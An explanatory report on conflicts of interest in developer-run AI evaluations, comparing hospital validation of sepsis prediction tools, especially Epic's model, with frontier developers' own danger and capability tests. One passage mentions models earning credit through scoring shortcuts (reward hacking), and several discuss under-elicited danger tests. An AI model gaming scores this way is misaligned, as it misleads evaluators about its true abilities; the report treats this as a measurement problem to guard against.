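# Conflicts of interest when AI developers judge the safety of their own systems

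## Who judges an AI system, and how accuracy and safety are measured

The company or research group that builds an AI system usually also produces the evidence that it works and is safe. A vendor of hospital software measures the accuracy of its own warning tool and gives the figures to hospitals that might buy it. A company that trains a chatbot tests it for dangerous abilities and publishes the results alongside the product. Both have a conflict of interest, meaning that they stand to gain or lose from the outcome of their own assessment. This does not determine whether the assessment is accurate, since a developer can report correct figures and an outsider with no stake can make serious mistakes.

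Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, has described the standard practice as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (from a keynote recounted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, see a "structural conflict of interest" at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies compete on capability, speed and market position, and they also decide when their own systems are too risky to release. The worry is optimistic bias, a systematic tendency for reported results to look better than the system's true performance or safety. How large that bias is, and how much of it comes from the developer's stake in the result, are empirical questions. They are hard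 to settle because ordinary statistical causes can also lower a score when somebody else runs the test.

### Who does the judging

For a tool that reads patients' records and raises an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the vendor usually reports the first accuracy figures. A hospital with the staff and time can then run the tool on its own patients, before or during its use there, which is called local validation. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews companies' test results but does not test products itself. According to the FDA's consumer guide, the evidence required depends on the device's risk. Makers of the highest-risk devices must show with valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. Makers of moderate-risk devices can generally obtain "510(k) clearance" by showing that their device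 is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

Some software does not go through this review. Since 2016, US law has excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, partly on the condition that clinicians can check the basis of a recommendation for themselves. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA staff members Faruq and Deoras (2026) classify a sepsis alarm as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output in a situation that demands quick action. They say a calculator of one-year mortality after a lung transplant, by contrast, can be among the functions for which the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules.

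When no regulator reviews the evidence, a hospital depends heavily on what the vendor discloses. From January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool had to show users 31 "source attributes", including who built the tool, who paid for it, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. The federal HTI-5 rule, finalised in October 2026, drops this requirement; Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, calls the disclosures "model cards". ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) gives the dates when the changes take effect, which fall around the turn of the year. After that, the vendor can choose whether to provide these facts, unless a contract or another law requires them.

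The developer's own staff do the core testing of a frontier model, which is called internal evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, describes two stages. Internal teams first check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with developing biological weapons. If it has, they apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The thresholds come from the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The results appear in a system card, the report that accompanies a model.

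Third-party evaluation is testing by any outside body, whether or not the company chose and paid the tester. Some evaluators work by arrangement with the developer and see material that the public does not. Government institutes also test models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* names two of them as testing partners, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Unaffiliated researchers mostly work with products that anyone can buy. The Frontier Model Forum, giving the companies' own account, says that outside assessments complement internal processes rather than replace them, and that developers choose the timing and depth of these assessments according to what they consider most useful.

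### New data and new people

Clinical researchers distinguish internal validation, a test on data from the same source the model was built on, from external validation, a test on data from another place or population. The definition concerns only the patients, not who runs the test, so a vendor that tests its tool at another hospital of its own choosing has carried out an external validation. The word "independent" is also ambiguous. Ramspek, Jager and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of prognostic models*, note that "independent external validation" generally means that somebody assembled the group of patients separately. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, complain that authors often use "independent" for the held-back part of a dataset they split at random.

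When the concern is conflicts of interest, independent validation means testing by people who did not build the model and have no stake in it, whatever data they use.

| | Data from the developer's source | Data from another place or population |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer runs the test** | Internal validation | External validation that is not independent |
| **People without a stake run the test** | Independent validation on the original data, such as a rerun of the developer's analysis | Independent external validation |

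A model can score lower on new data even if nobody was biased. One reason is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. Ramspek and colleagues describe a dataset in which half the patients with kidney failure happened to wear red socks. An overfitted model might treat sock colour as a predictor, and it would fail on the next group of patients. Another reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is later used on. Hospitals treat different patients, measure things differently and change their practices over time. For this reason, the 2026 paper *From bedside to bench* says that no tool can ever be considered "fully validated".

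Ramspek and colleagues recommend that different researchers run the external validation in a separate study, since a developer who sees a poor external result may be tempted to adjust the formula until it improves. Collins and colleagues warn that an analyst who splits the data at random may be similarly tempted to repeat the split until the test portion gives a pleasing result. They also suspect that developers are less likely to publish an external validation that shows weak performance.

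If a system is less accurate in an outsider's external validation than in its developer's internal validation, the drop has at least two possible explanations, because both the data and the evaluators changed. To separate them, researchers can hold one fixed, for instance by having outsiders rerun the test on the developer's data. This requires access to the data or the model, which a commercial vendor may refuse. Researchers call it an authorship effect when studies by a tool's designers report better results than studies by others. The term describes only the difference in results, which could still come from either the data or the evaluators.

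When a hospital validates a tool it bought, it tests the tool on new patients and is usually independent of the developer. A hospital that tests a model built by its own staff is judging its own work, however careful the testing is. For frontier models, the closest equivalent to new patients is a set of new tasks. If questions from a public test have leaked into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization, and outsiders who reuse those questions will repeat the error.

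### What the accuracy figures measure

Suppose a sepsis tool runs on 1,000 patients, 70 of whom have sepsis. It flags 42 of those 70 and 93 of the 930 without sepsis.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| **No sepsis** | 93 | 837 | 930 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, which here is 42 of 70, or 60%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true cases, which here is 42 of 135, or 31%. A nurse who answers every alert will find sepsis in fewer than one patient in three, and the tool will miss 28 patients who have sepsis.

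PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. At a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same tool might still catch 60% of cases and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else. It would then produce 12 true alerts and 98 false ones, and PPV would drop to 11% without anyone misreporting anything.

Both figures also depend on the threshold at which the tool raises an alert. The AUC, or AUROC, does not, because it measures how well the tool ranks patients by risk. Pairing each of the 70 patients who have sepsis with each of the 930 who do not gives 65,100 pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher risk score. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ramspek and colleagues report that researchers generally regard 0.6 as rather poor and 0.8 as good.

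The alert table shows only that the AUC is between 0.54 and 0.96. Every flagged patient scored higher than every unflagged one, so 42 × 837 pairs, or 54%, are certainly in the right order and 28 × 93 pairs, or 4%, are certainly in the wrong order. The order of the other 42% depends on scores that the table does not show. A vendor who quotes only an AUC and a hospital that counts only alerts can therefore both be right and still seem to be describing different products.

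Ranking also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are realistic. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. In the example, the average predicted risk should be close to 7%, and about one in five patients given a 20% risk should turn out to have sepsis. If a programmer halved every predicted risk, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but doctors would see risks half as high as the real ones.

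All four measures depend on earlier decisions about what counts as a case of sepsis and how far ahead the tool has to predict it. Whoever makes those decisions can change all four results without changing the software.

### Which errors flatter the developer

A high score helps sell a diagnostic tool, so optimistic bias inflates the score. In tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone develop a biological weapon, optimistic bias instead understates what the model can do, because a low score lets the developer release it with fewer safeguards. The same company may therefore want a high score on a programming benchmark that customers read and a low score on a hacking test, where a high score would oblige it to add protections, even though the skills overlap.

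A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into getting the model's best performance. Evaluators reword the instructions, let the model reason for longer, give it tools, and build a "harness", the software through which it acts, keeps track of information and retries failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of long hacking exercises, where a model performs better with a harness that condenses and preserves its earlier work. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". If a score is still rising with more effort, OpenAI wants the report to present it as a lower bound. Tests of safeguards have the same weakness, since a weak attack makes a defence look strong.

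In both settings, doing the least work tends to produce a flattering result, even when no one intends to mislead. A vendor that skips proper validation reports an accuracy figure that still includes any inflation from overfitting. A frontier developer that runs a danger test only once, on default settings, is likely to get a low danger score.

Evaluation errors can also hurt the developer by overstating a model's abilities. A model sometimes earns credit through a shortcut in the scoring, known as reward hacking, and an evaluator who misses this will rate it too highly. Tuning the evaluation too closely to its test items can have the same effect. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends trying out prompts on a handful of items, tuning on roughly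 70 to 80%, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported score. It counts tuning and reporting on the same items among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Outside evaluators face all of this, often with less time and money than the developer. Brundage and colleagues concede that evaluators without conflicts of interest often lack the access they need to assess risk. An outsider may even be unknowingly testing a degraded copy of the model. In its guidance, the network suggests checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This is sensible, but it relies on the developer's own figures to validate a test meant to hold the developer to account.

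### Five powers a developer can hold

A structural separation takes one or more of five powers from the developer: choosing the evaluator, paying it, controlling the test, controlling publication and deciding on release. An arrangement can remove one power and leave the developer with the rest, so readers learn little from the label "independent" until they know which powers the developer has lost.

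A developer that chooses its evaluator can look for a lenient one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, along with cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. An evaluator who hopes for another contract also has a reason to please the developer, even if nobody asks for a favorable result. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depends on a fee from the company it is testing. Under the plan, the first money would come from the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, so it matters who distributes it.

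Whoever controls a test decides the tasks, the measures, the time allowed and the depth of access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the measures instead of checking the ones a company has already picked. Another approach is to keep the test data hidden so that developers cannot tune their models to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does this in a programme that PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports.

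Control over publication is harder to hand over completely. Evaluators who see confidential material usually work under private contracts, and the developer can influence when the findings are published and how much is included. Some secrecy is legitimate. In a piece that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive datasets on chemical or biological hazards and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. But a developer with the right to withhold dangerous details could also use it to withhold embarrassing ones.

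The power to decide on release can be separate from control over the rest of the evaluation. The FDA decides whether a high-risk medical device may go on sale, but the manufacturer runs or commissions the tests that the agency reviews. A hospital that tests a purchased sepsis tool on its own patients chooses and pays the evaluators, designs the test, and can decline to use the tool. But it cannot stop the vendor from selling the same tool to other hospitals based on the vendor's own figures.

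## How a stake in the result can bias an evaluation

An evaluator makes dozens of small choices before producing a figure, many with more than one defensible option. A developer that controls the test makes these choices knowing which options would help it sell the product or release the model. The result can be too favourable even if nobody lies. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, are convinced that very few researchers intend to cheat. They think the preferences behind convenient choices often work subconsciously, even in studies intended to be neutral.

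### Choosing what to count

The sepsis tool in the earlier example flagged 42 of 70 patients with sepsis. Suppose 15 of those alerts came after a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. A vendor that counts alerts at any point in the hospital stay would report a sensitivity of 60%, while one that counts only alerts before treatment would report 39% (27 of 70). Suppose also that ten of the 28 missed patients had too few measurements on file for a reliable score. If the vendor excludes them, the 60% rises to 70% (42 of 60). Each figure is accurate for what it measures, and a vendor could defend each choice on medical grounds. Vendors can also choose among definitions of sepsis, and Epic's choice for its own sepsis model was disputed once hospitals tested the model.

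A vendor can also bias an evaluation through its choice of alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, so a vendor that sees the results before setting the threshold can pick the one that most improves the figure it plans to advertise.

Nießl and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison, run on 18 datasets, of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival. They considered eight subsets of the data, two measures of performance and four ways of filling in results where a method had failed to run. Those options alone allow 64 versions of the comparison, and the choice of how to combine scores across datasets adds more. Nießl and colleagues do not question the original team's choices, but they point out that readers of any such study cannot check whether the researchers made their choices before or after seeing the results. Boulesteix (2015),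 in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, recommends setting the criteria for datasets first and then reporting results for every dataset that meets them, including those on which the new method does badly.

### Tuning the system to the test

A developer can fit a system to a test without training on the test data. Boulesteix describes a researcher who measures a method's error on a few datasets, changes the method, measures again and keeps the changes that helped. After enough rounds the error looks small, partly because the method has overfitted those datasets.

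Evaluations can also be biased when developers search for the instructions that get the best score from a language model. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish how well the winning instructions did on the questions used in the search from how well the whole procedure, searching and then deploying the winner, will do on new questions. Customers care about performance on new questions, which the winner's score doesn't measure. In experiments with eleven openly available models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, reporting the winner's score could change the conclusion about whether the tuned setup beat the default one. Zhang and colleagues propose choosing among the finalists with one part of a fresh set of questions, scoring them on the rest, and averaging over many such splits.

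### Reporting the best of several versions

A developer can reasonably build several versions of a system and release the one that scores best. But it is a mistake to publish the score used to choose that version, because luck probably inflated it.

Suppose *k* versions all have a true AUC of 0.75. Each estimate carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.02. Statisticians have tabulated the expected value of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for five draws and 1.87 for 20. The expected best score is therefore:

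- for *k* = 5: 0.75 + 1.16 × 0.02 = 0.773
- for *k* = 20: 0.75 + 1.87 × 0.02 = 0.787

The winner's expected score falls back to 0.75 on new patients, even though the software has not got worse and the patients need not be different.

On a danger test, the developer would prefer a low score, so choosing which result to report can bias the score downward. Suppose a model's true success rate on a kind of hacking task is 40%, and each version of the test has about 100 tasks, which gives a standard error of roughly 5 percentage points. If the developer tries several equally hard versions and reports the lowest score, the expected score falls further below 40% as the number of versions grows.

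| Versions tried | Multiplier | Expected best AUC (truth: 0.75) | Expected lowest danger score (truth: 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 40.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.761 | 37.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.773 | 34.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.781 | 32.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.787 | 30.7% |

If the company's safety framework requires extra safeguards at 35%, a single test wrongly clears the model about 16% of the time. With five versions, the chance that at least one falls below 35% is 58%, and with 20 it is 97%.

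These figures depend on the errors being independent. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) proved how large the inflation can get when the errors are independent, whatever their distribution. For the five sepsis models, their bound is 0.028, not far above the 0.023 that the normal distribution gives.

A developer usually runs all versions of its system on the same patients or questions, so an unusually easy set raises every version's score and does not help one version beat another. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of one language model using a total of 64 MMLU-Pro questions. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was too high by about 3 percentage points on average. When each configuration got its own eight questions, it was too high by about 19.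 Much of that difference arises because a test of eight questions is very noisy, but across all their experiments, sharing questions made the median inflation 4.9 times smaller for the same total number of questions.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that searches automatically for good machine-learning models, also found less inflation than the simple formula suggests. It measured inflation of 0.27 percentage points of accuracy at the largest search budget, against a theoretical bound of 1.30, although the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. According to *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), selection bias is mainly a problem of small samples and becomes negligible once one candidate is clearly ahead. More data also helps when the versions are equally good. With four times as many patients, the standard error in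 the sepsis example halves and the best of 20 versions scores 0.769 instead of 0.787.

So picking the best-scoring version is unlikely, by itself, to explain a very large drop in AUC on a big dataset. It matters more when the test is small, the versions score similarly and the result is near a threshold or a rival's score, as may happen when a company tests several variants privately before entering one on a public leaderboard. A disinterested researcher who reports the winning score makes the same mistake, but a stake in the result makes an evaluator more willing to try a twentieth version and less willing to pay for a fresh test that will probably give a lower score.

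### Stopping early and leaving results out

Elicitation has no natural end, so an evaluator stops when time runs out or the answer seems good enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating dangerous capabilities as still nascent, with unexpected capabilities often turning up after release. Suppose a model scores 20% on a danger test with basic instructions, 28% with better tools and 33% after another week's work, and the threshold is 35%. A team with a launch date has a reason to stop there, even though finding the model's limits would take more work.

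People also check unwelcome surprises for errors more carefully than welcome ones. If the first danger score is alarmingly high, the developer's staff will probably look for a bug or a shortcut in the scoring. Correcting any real error they find makes that result more accurate. But if they check low scores less carefully, they will remove more of the errors that hurt the company than of those that help it. Brundage and colleagues describe more direct pressure on safety teams to narrow an evaluation's scope or sign off early to meet a release date.

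A stake in the result can also influence what gets published after testing. Boulesteix argues that authors will have to oversell their methods as long as journal editors reject sound work because the improvement is modest. AI companies can use good capability results as advertising, but opposing lawyers can use results about risks against them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and notes that reporting risks could increase a company's liability. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that developers will be reluctant to share stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards.

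### Why buyers might see through silence

Economists have a well-known argument that withholding bad results should not work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in a box, from zero to 100, and who may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague or staying silent. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist, who has no competitors whose fuller disclosures would make a vague one look bad.

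*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of evidence and can hide some but not falsify any. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything. A hospital that reasoned this way would assume that a vendor of a sepsis prediction model had terrible external validation results if it published none, and every vendor with better results would publish them.

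In a second version of the model, the buyer has time for only a few pieces of evidence, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer knows how many pieces exist and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown, so the cherry-picking does not fool the buyer. Similarly, a hospital that knew the vendor had tested 20 equally good versions could correct the best-of-20 score by subtracting 0.037 from 0.787 to get 0.75.

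### When outsiders cannot tell which tests were run

The hospital cannot make that correction if it doesn't know whether the vendor tested one version or 20. Milgrom says explicitly that a buyer in the model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold some information even when releasing it would not harm the business. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises the setting as one in which a sender may have no evidence, so a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

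Suppose the true AUCs of sepsis tools are spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.80, half of the vendors have learned theirs from an outside test, and buyers pay according to the AUC they expect. Vendors can prove the results they have, but an untested vendor cannot prove that it has none. If every tested vendor published, buyers would expect an AUC of 0.70 from the rest, the average for untested tools, so any vendor with a result below 0.70 would do better to withhold it. As those vendors withhold their results, the average AUC among vendors that publish nothing falls, and buyers lower their estimate until it settles at 0.683. Vendors with results below that, about 41% of those tested, keep them private. If 90% of vendors have been tested, 24% of the tested vendors still withhold their results. All tested vendors publish only when buyers are certain that every vendor has a result.

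The buyers in this calculation are right on average, though they overvalue the worst tools and undervalue good ones that nobody has tested. Real people seem to be less careful. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

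Publishing one test in full does not prevent bias if the developer can run others in private and choose which results to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who announces a first experiment, reports its outcome whatever it is, and may then run more experiments and show only the outcomes it likes. If outsiders know the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can account for all of them and lose no credibility. If they are sufficiently unsure of that number, and the sender could gain from showing extra results selectively, its credibility suffers. Outsiders who are this unsure will also discount an honest developer's good results.

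Dai and colleagues use drug trials as their example. They cite a count of 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to submit results to the US regulator within one year. Results for 40.9% of the trials met that deadline. Many of the late results may have been harmless, but the drug company Merck also delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

Outsiders know even less about how many tests a frontier developer has run. An outside evaluation does not necessarily fix this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes letting outside assessors work inside the companies, suggests that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to agree to an assessment, but it also means the public may never see a bad result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*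 (2025) reviewed 12 providers' frameworks and found none that committed to letting outside evaluators report without suppression.

### The case for letting developers evaluate

Developers have advantages as evaluators. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) recognise the conflict of interest but list high expertise and low cost among the benefits of having companies design their own evaluations. A company's staff can work with the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) and can retrain a copy to see what it does without its safeguards. They know which earlier versions behaved oddly, and they can start evaluating before the model is finished, when changing it is cheapest.

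Time and access matter most for elicitation, which often requires many rounds of adjustment to one particular model. An independent evaluator with less of both may therefore rate the model as less dangerous than the company's own team does. Thurnherr and colleagues also argue that when a risk could cause harm soon and no good test exists, whichever capable organisation can build one fastest should do so. Developers who bring in outside evaluators also have to protect trade secrets and assign staff to support them.

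Liability and reputation give a company selfish reasons to find faults. In a second model in Grossman's paper, buyers cannot verify quality but can see whether the product breaks down, so a seller that offers less than a full warranty reveals that it expects breakdowns. Similarly, a company that must pay for the harm its system causes wants accurate tests, at least for its own use. A vendor that expects hospitals to run local validation also has reason not to promise a higher AUC than they will soon measure in their own patients.

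But this depends on people noticing the failure and tracing it to the product. Patients with sepsis die for many reasons, and a hospital may never learn that a missed alert made the difference. For the worst harms that frontier developers test for, damages could exceed what the company can pay. Liability may also lead a company to test well but publish little, because a thorough investigation of a danger creates a document that a court may later read. This is a reason to trust the company's engineers more than its public statements.

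The strongest argument for developer evaluation supports using the developer's knowledge and access. It does not show that the developer alone should decide which results count and which ones outsiders see. Brundage and colleagues add that developers have a limited ability to anticipate the external risks of their systems, so even a perfectly motivated internal team could miss some of those risks.

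### Splitting the gap into parts

When a later test gives a lower accuracy figure than the developer's, the difference can be written as a sum:

**developer's figure − later figure = overfitting + distribution shift + differing definitions + selective choice + random error**

Suppose a vendor advertises an AUC of 0.83 for its sepsis model, but a hospital that buys it measures 0.70. The 0.83 was the best score among several equally good versions, which averaged 0.81 on the same data. On new patients from the vendor's original hospitals, the chosen version scores 0.78. With the buyer's definition of sepsis, it scores 0.74 on those same patients, and with the same definition it scores 0.70 on the buyer's own patients. If each test is large enough for random error to be negligible, the gap of 0.13 divides as follows.

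| Part of the gap | Size in the example | Can a conflict of interest cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective choice | 0.02 | Yes, by encouraging the developer to try more options and report the best |
| Overfitting | 0.03 | Partly: it arises without any motive, but a developer may neglect to remove it |
| Differing definitions | 0.04 | Sometimes: either definition may have a sound medical reason |
| Distribution shift | 0.04 | Mostly not, although a developer can choose an unusually easy population for its own test |

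A conflict of interest could therefore have caused anything from none of the 0.13 to nearly all of it, and the total alone doesn't show how much. The total can also hide bias, because if the buyer's patients were easier to classify than the vendor's, the contribution from distribution shift would be negative and could cancel out an inflated figure. The size of each contribution also depends somewhat on the order of the steps, because a change of definition may matter more at one hospital than at another.

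On a test for danger, a low score favors the developer rather than a high one, and a later evaluator tends to find a higher score than the developer did. One possible cause is unequal elicitation, where one team works harder than the other to draw out what the model can do. This counts as a difference in definitions if the two teams simply settled on different amounts of effort, and as selective choice if the developer stopped because it liked the score.

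A later evaluator who hopes to publish a striking failure may also prefer a definition that produces one. A hospital can limit disputes over the definition by scoring its own patients twice, once under its own definition of sepsis and once under the vendor's.

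## Hospital tests of Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. Since 2018 the software has offered a model that warns staff about sepsis, and Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals have tested both versions against Epic's own accuracy figures. Version 1 was much less accurate than Epic had reported and version 2 was about as accurate as reported, although Epic had the same commercial interest both times.

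### The Michigan test of version 1

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model adds up weighted facts from a patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medications, to produce a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8. Its information sheet reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The model did not need FDA review before hospitals started using it, and no formal system monitored its performance across sites, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*.

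In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 people between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). About 7% of the hospitalizations involved sepsis, which the researchers defined roughly as Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) do. The model's AUC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

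The researchers set the alert threshold at 6. Mind Matters (2021) gives enough of the counts to reconstruct the rest.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| **No sepsis** | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| **Total** | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases (843 of 2,552). Sepsis occurred in 12% of the hospitalizations with an alert (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Random alerts in 18% of hospitalizations would have caught about 463 cases, so the model caught a little under twice as many as chance would.

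### Why Epic's figure was higher

Singh blamed the way Epic had defined sepsis. First, Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals and even departments. Second, Epic had timed the onset of sepsis by when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh argued that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict which cases clinicians would notice and when, even though clinicians miss some cases.

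The model also used antibiotics as an input, which can cause what researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon and orders antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at two o'clock. The order raises the patient's score at the next update. If a test includes every score before two o'clock, the higher score counts as an early warning, even though the doctor already suspected an infection.

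Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing mattered. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis, removing more of the later scores each time. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis) as signs of treatment.

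| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. This matters in practice because signs of treatment appeared before patients met the formal criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases. Jenna Wiens, the corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

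Predicting earlier is also harder, because the patient's record contains less information. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a basic comparison model that did not use doctors' orders as inputs. When they excluded scores from after treatment began, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough estimate, 0.09 of the 0.15 drop for Epic's model came from the harder task, and the other 0.06 from its greater dependence on what doctors had already done.

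The gap between Epic's AUC range and the 2021 result was 0.13 to 0.20. In Kamran and colleagues' data, the AUC differed by 0.25 depending on whether they counted all scores up to discharge or only those before onset, with the same software, patients and researchers. A timing rule alone could therefore have produced the whole gap. The data don't show how much of it came from timing, because Epic's rule was not the same as counting every score up to discharge.

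A test at another hospital also suggests that the definition of sepsis mattered more than who ran the test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Cull and colleagues, who were not Epic staff but identified sepsis from billing codes, as Epic had done. They measured an AUC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range.

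Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of the onset and timing of sepsis. That seems fair about Epic's arithmetic, but hospitals were installing an early warning system. A figure that gives credit for warnings issued after doctors have acted does not measure how well such a system works.

It is harder to say whether Epic chose the definition because it made the model look better. Epic later told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that the current international consensus definition, Sepsis-3, did not exist when it developed the first model. The dates partly support this. Epic's training data ended in 2015 and researchers published Sepsis-3 in 2016, but the model reached the market about two years after that. Epic therefore had time to retest the finished model under the new definition, although no rule required it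 to and experts still disagreed about which definition was best.

### Epic's replies

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the researchers' setup hypothetical. It said they had picked a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team checking many patients, and had not done the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model.

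The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, though. The model missed two thirds of the cases at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one, and the AUC would still have been 0.63. Local tuning probably would not have changed the AUC much either. According to Dutta and colleagues, version 1 had fixed weights, so hospitals could adjust little except the threshold and how staff responded to alerts.

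Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. The researchers had criticised the model because only 7% of sepsis patients were found this way. Since 183 is 7% of the 2,552 sepsis patients, both sides appear to have been describing the same people. Whether 183 is a good result depends on how much work it would take to find them. With 6,971 alerts, staff would have evaluated about 38 patients for each of the 183.

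Epic said that customers had complete transparency into the model. The 2021 researchers were concerned that people other than customers lacked this access. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database quotes their complaint about "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents" for proprietary models.

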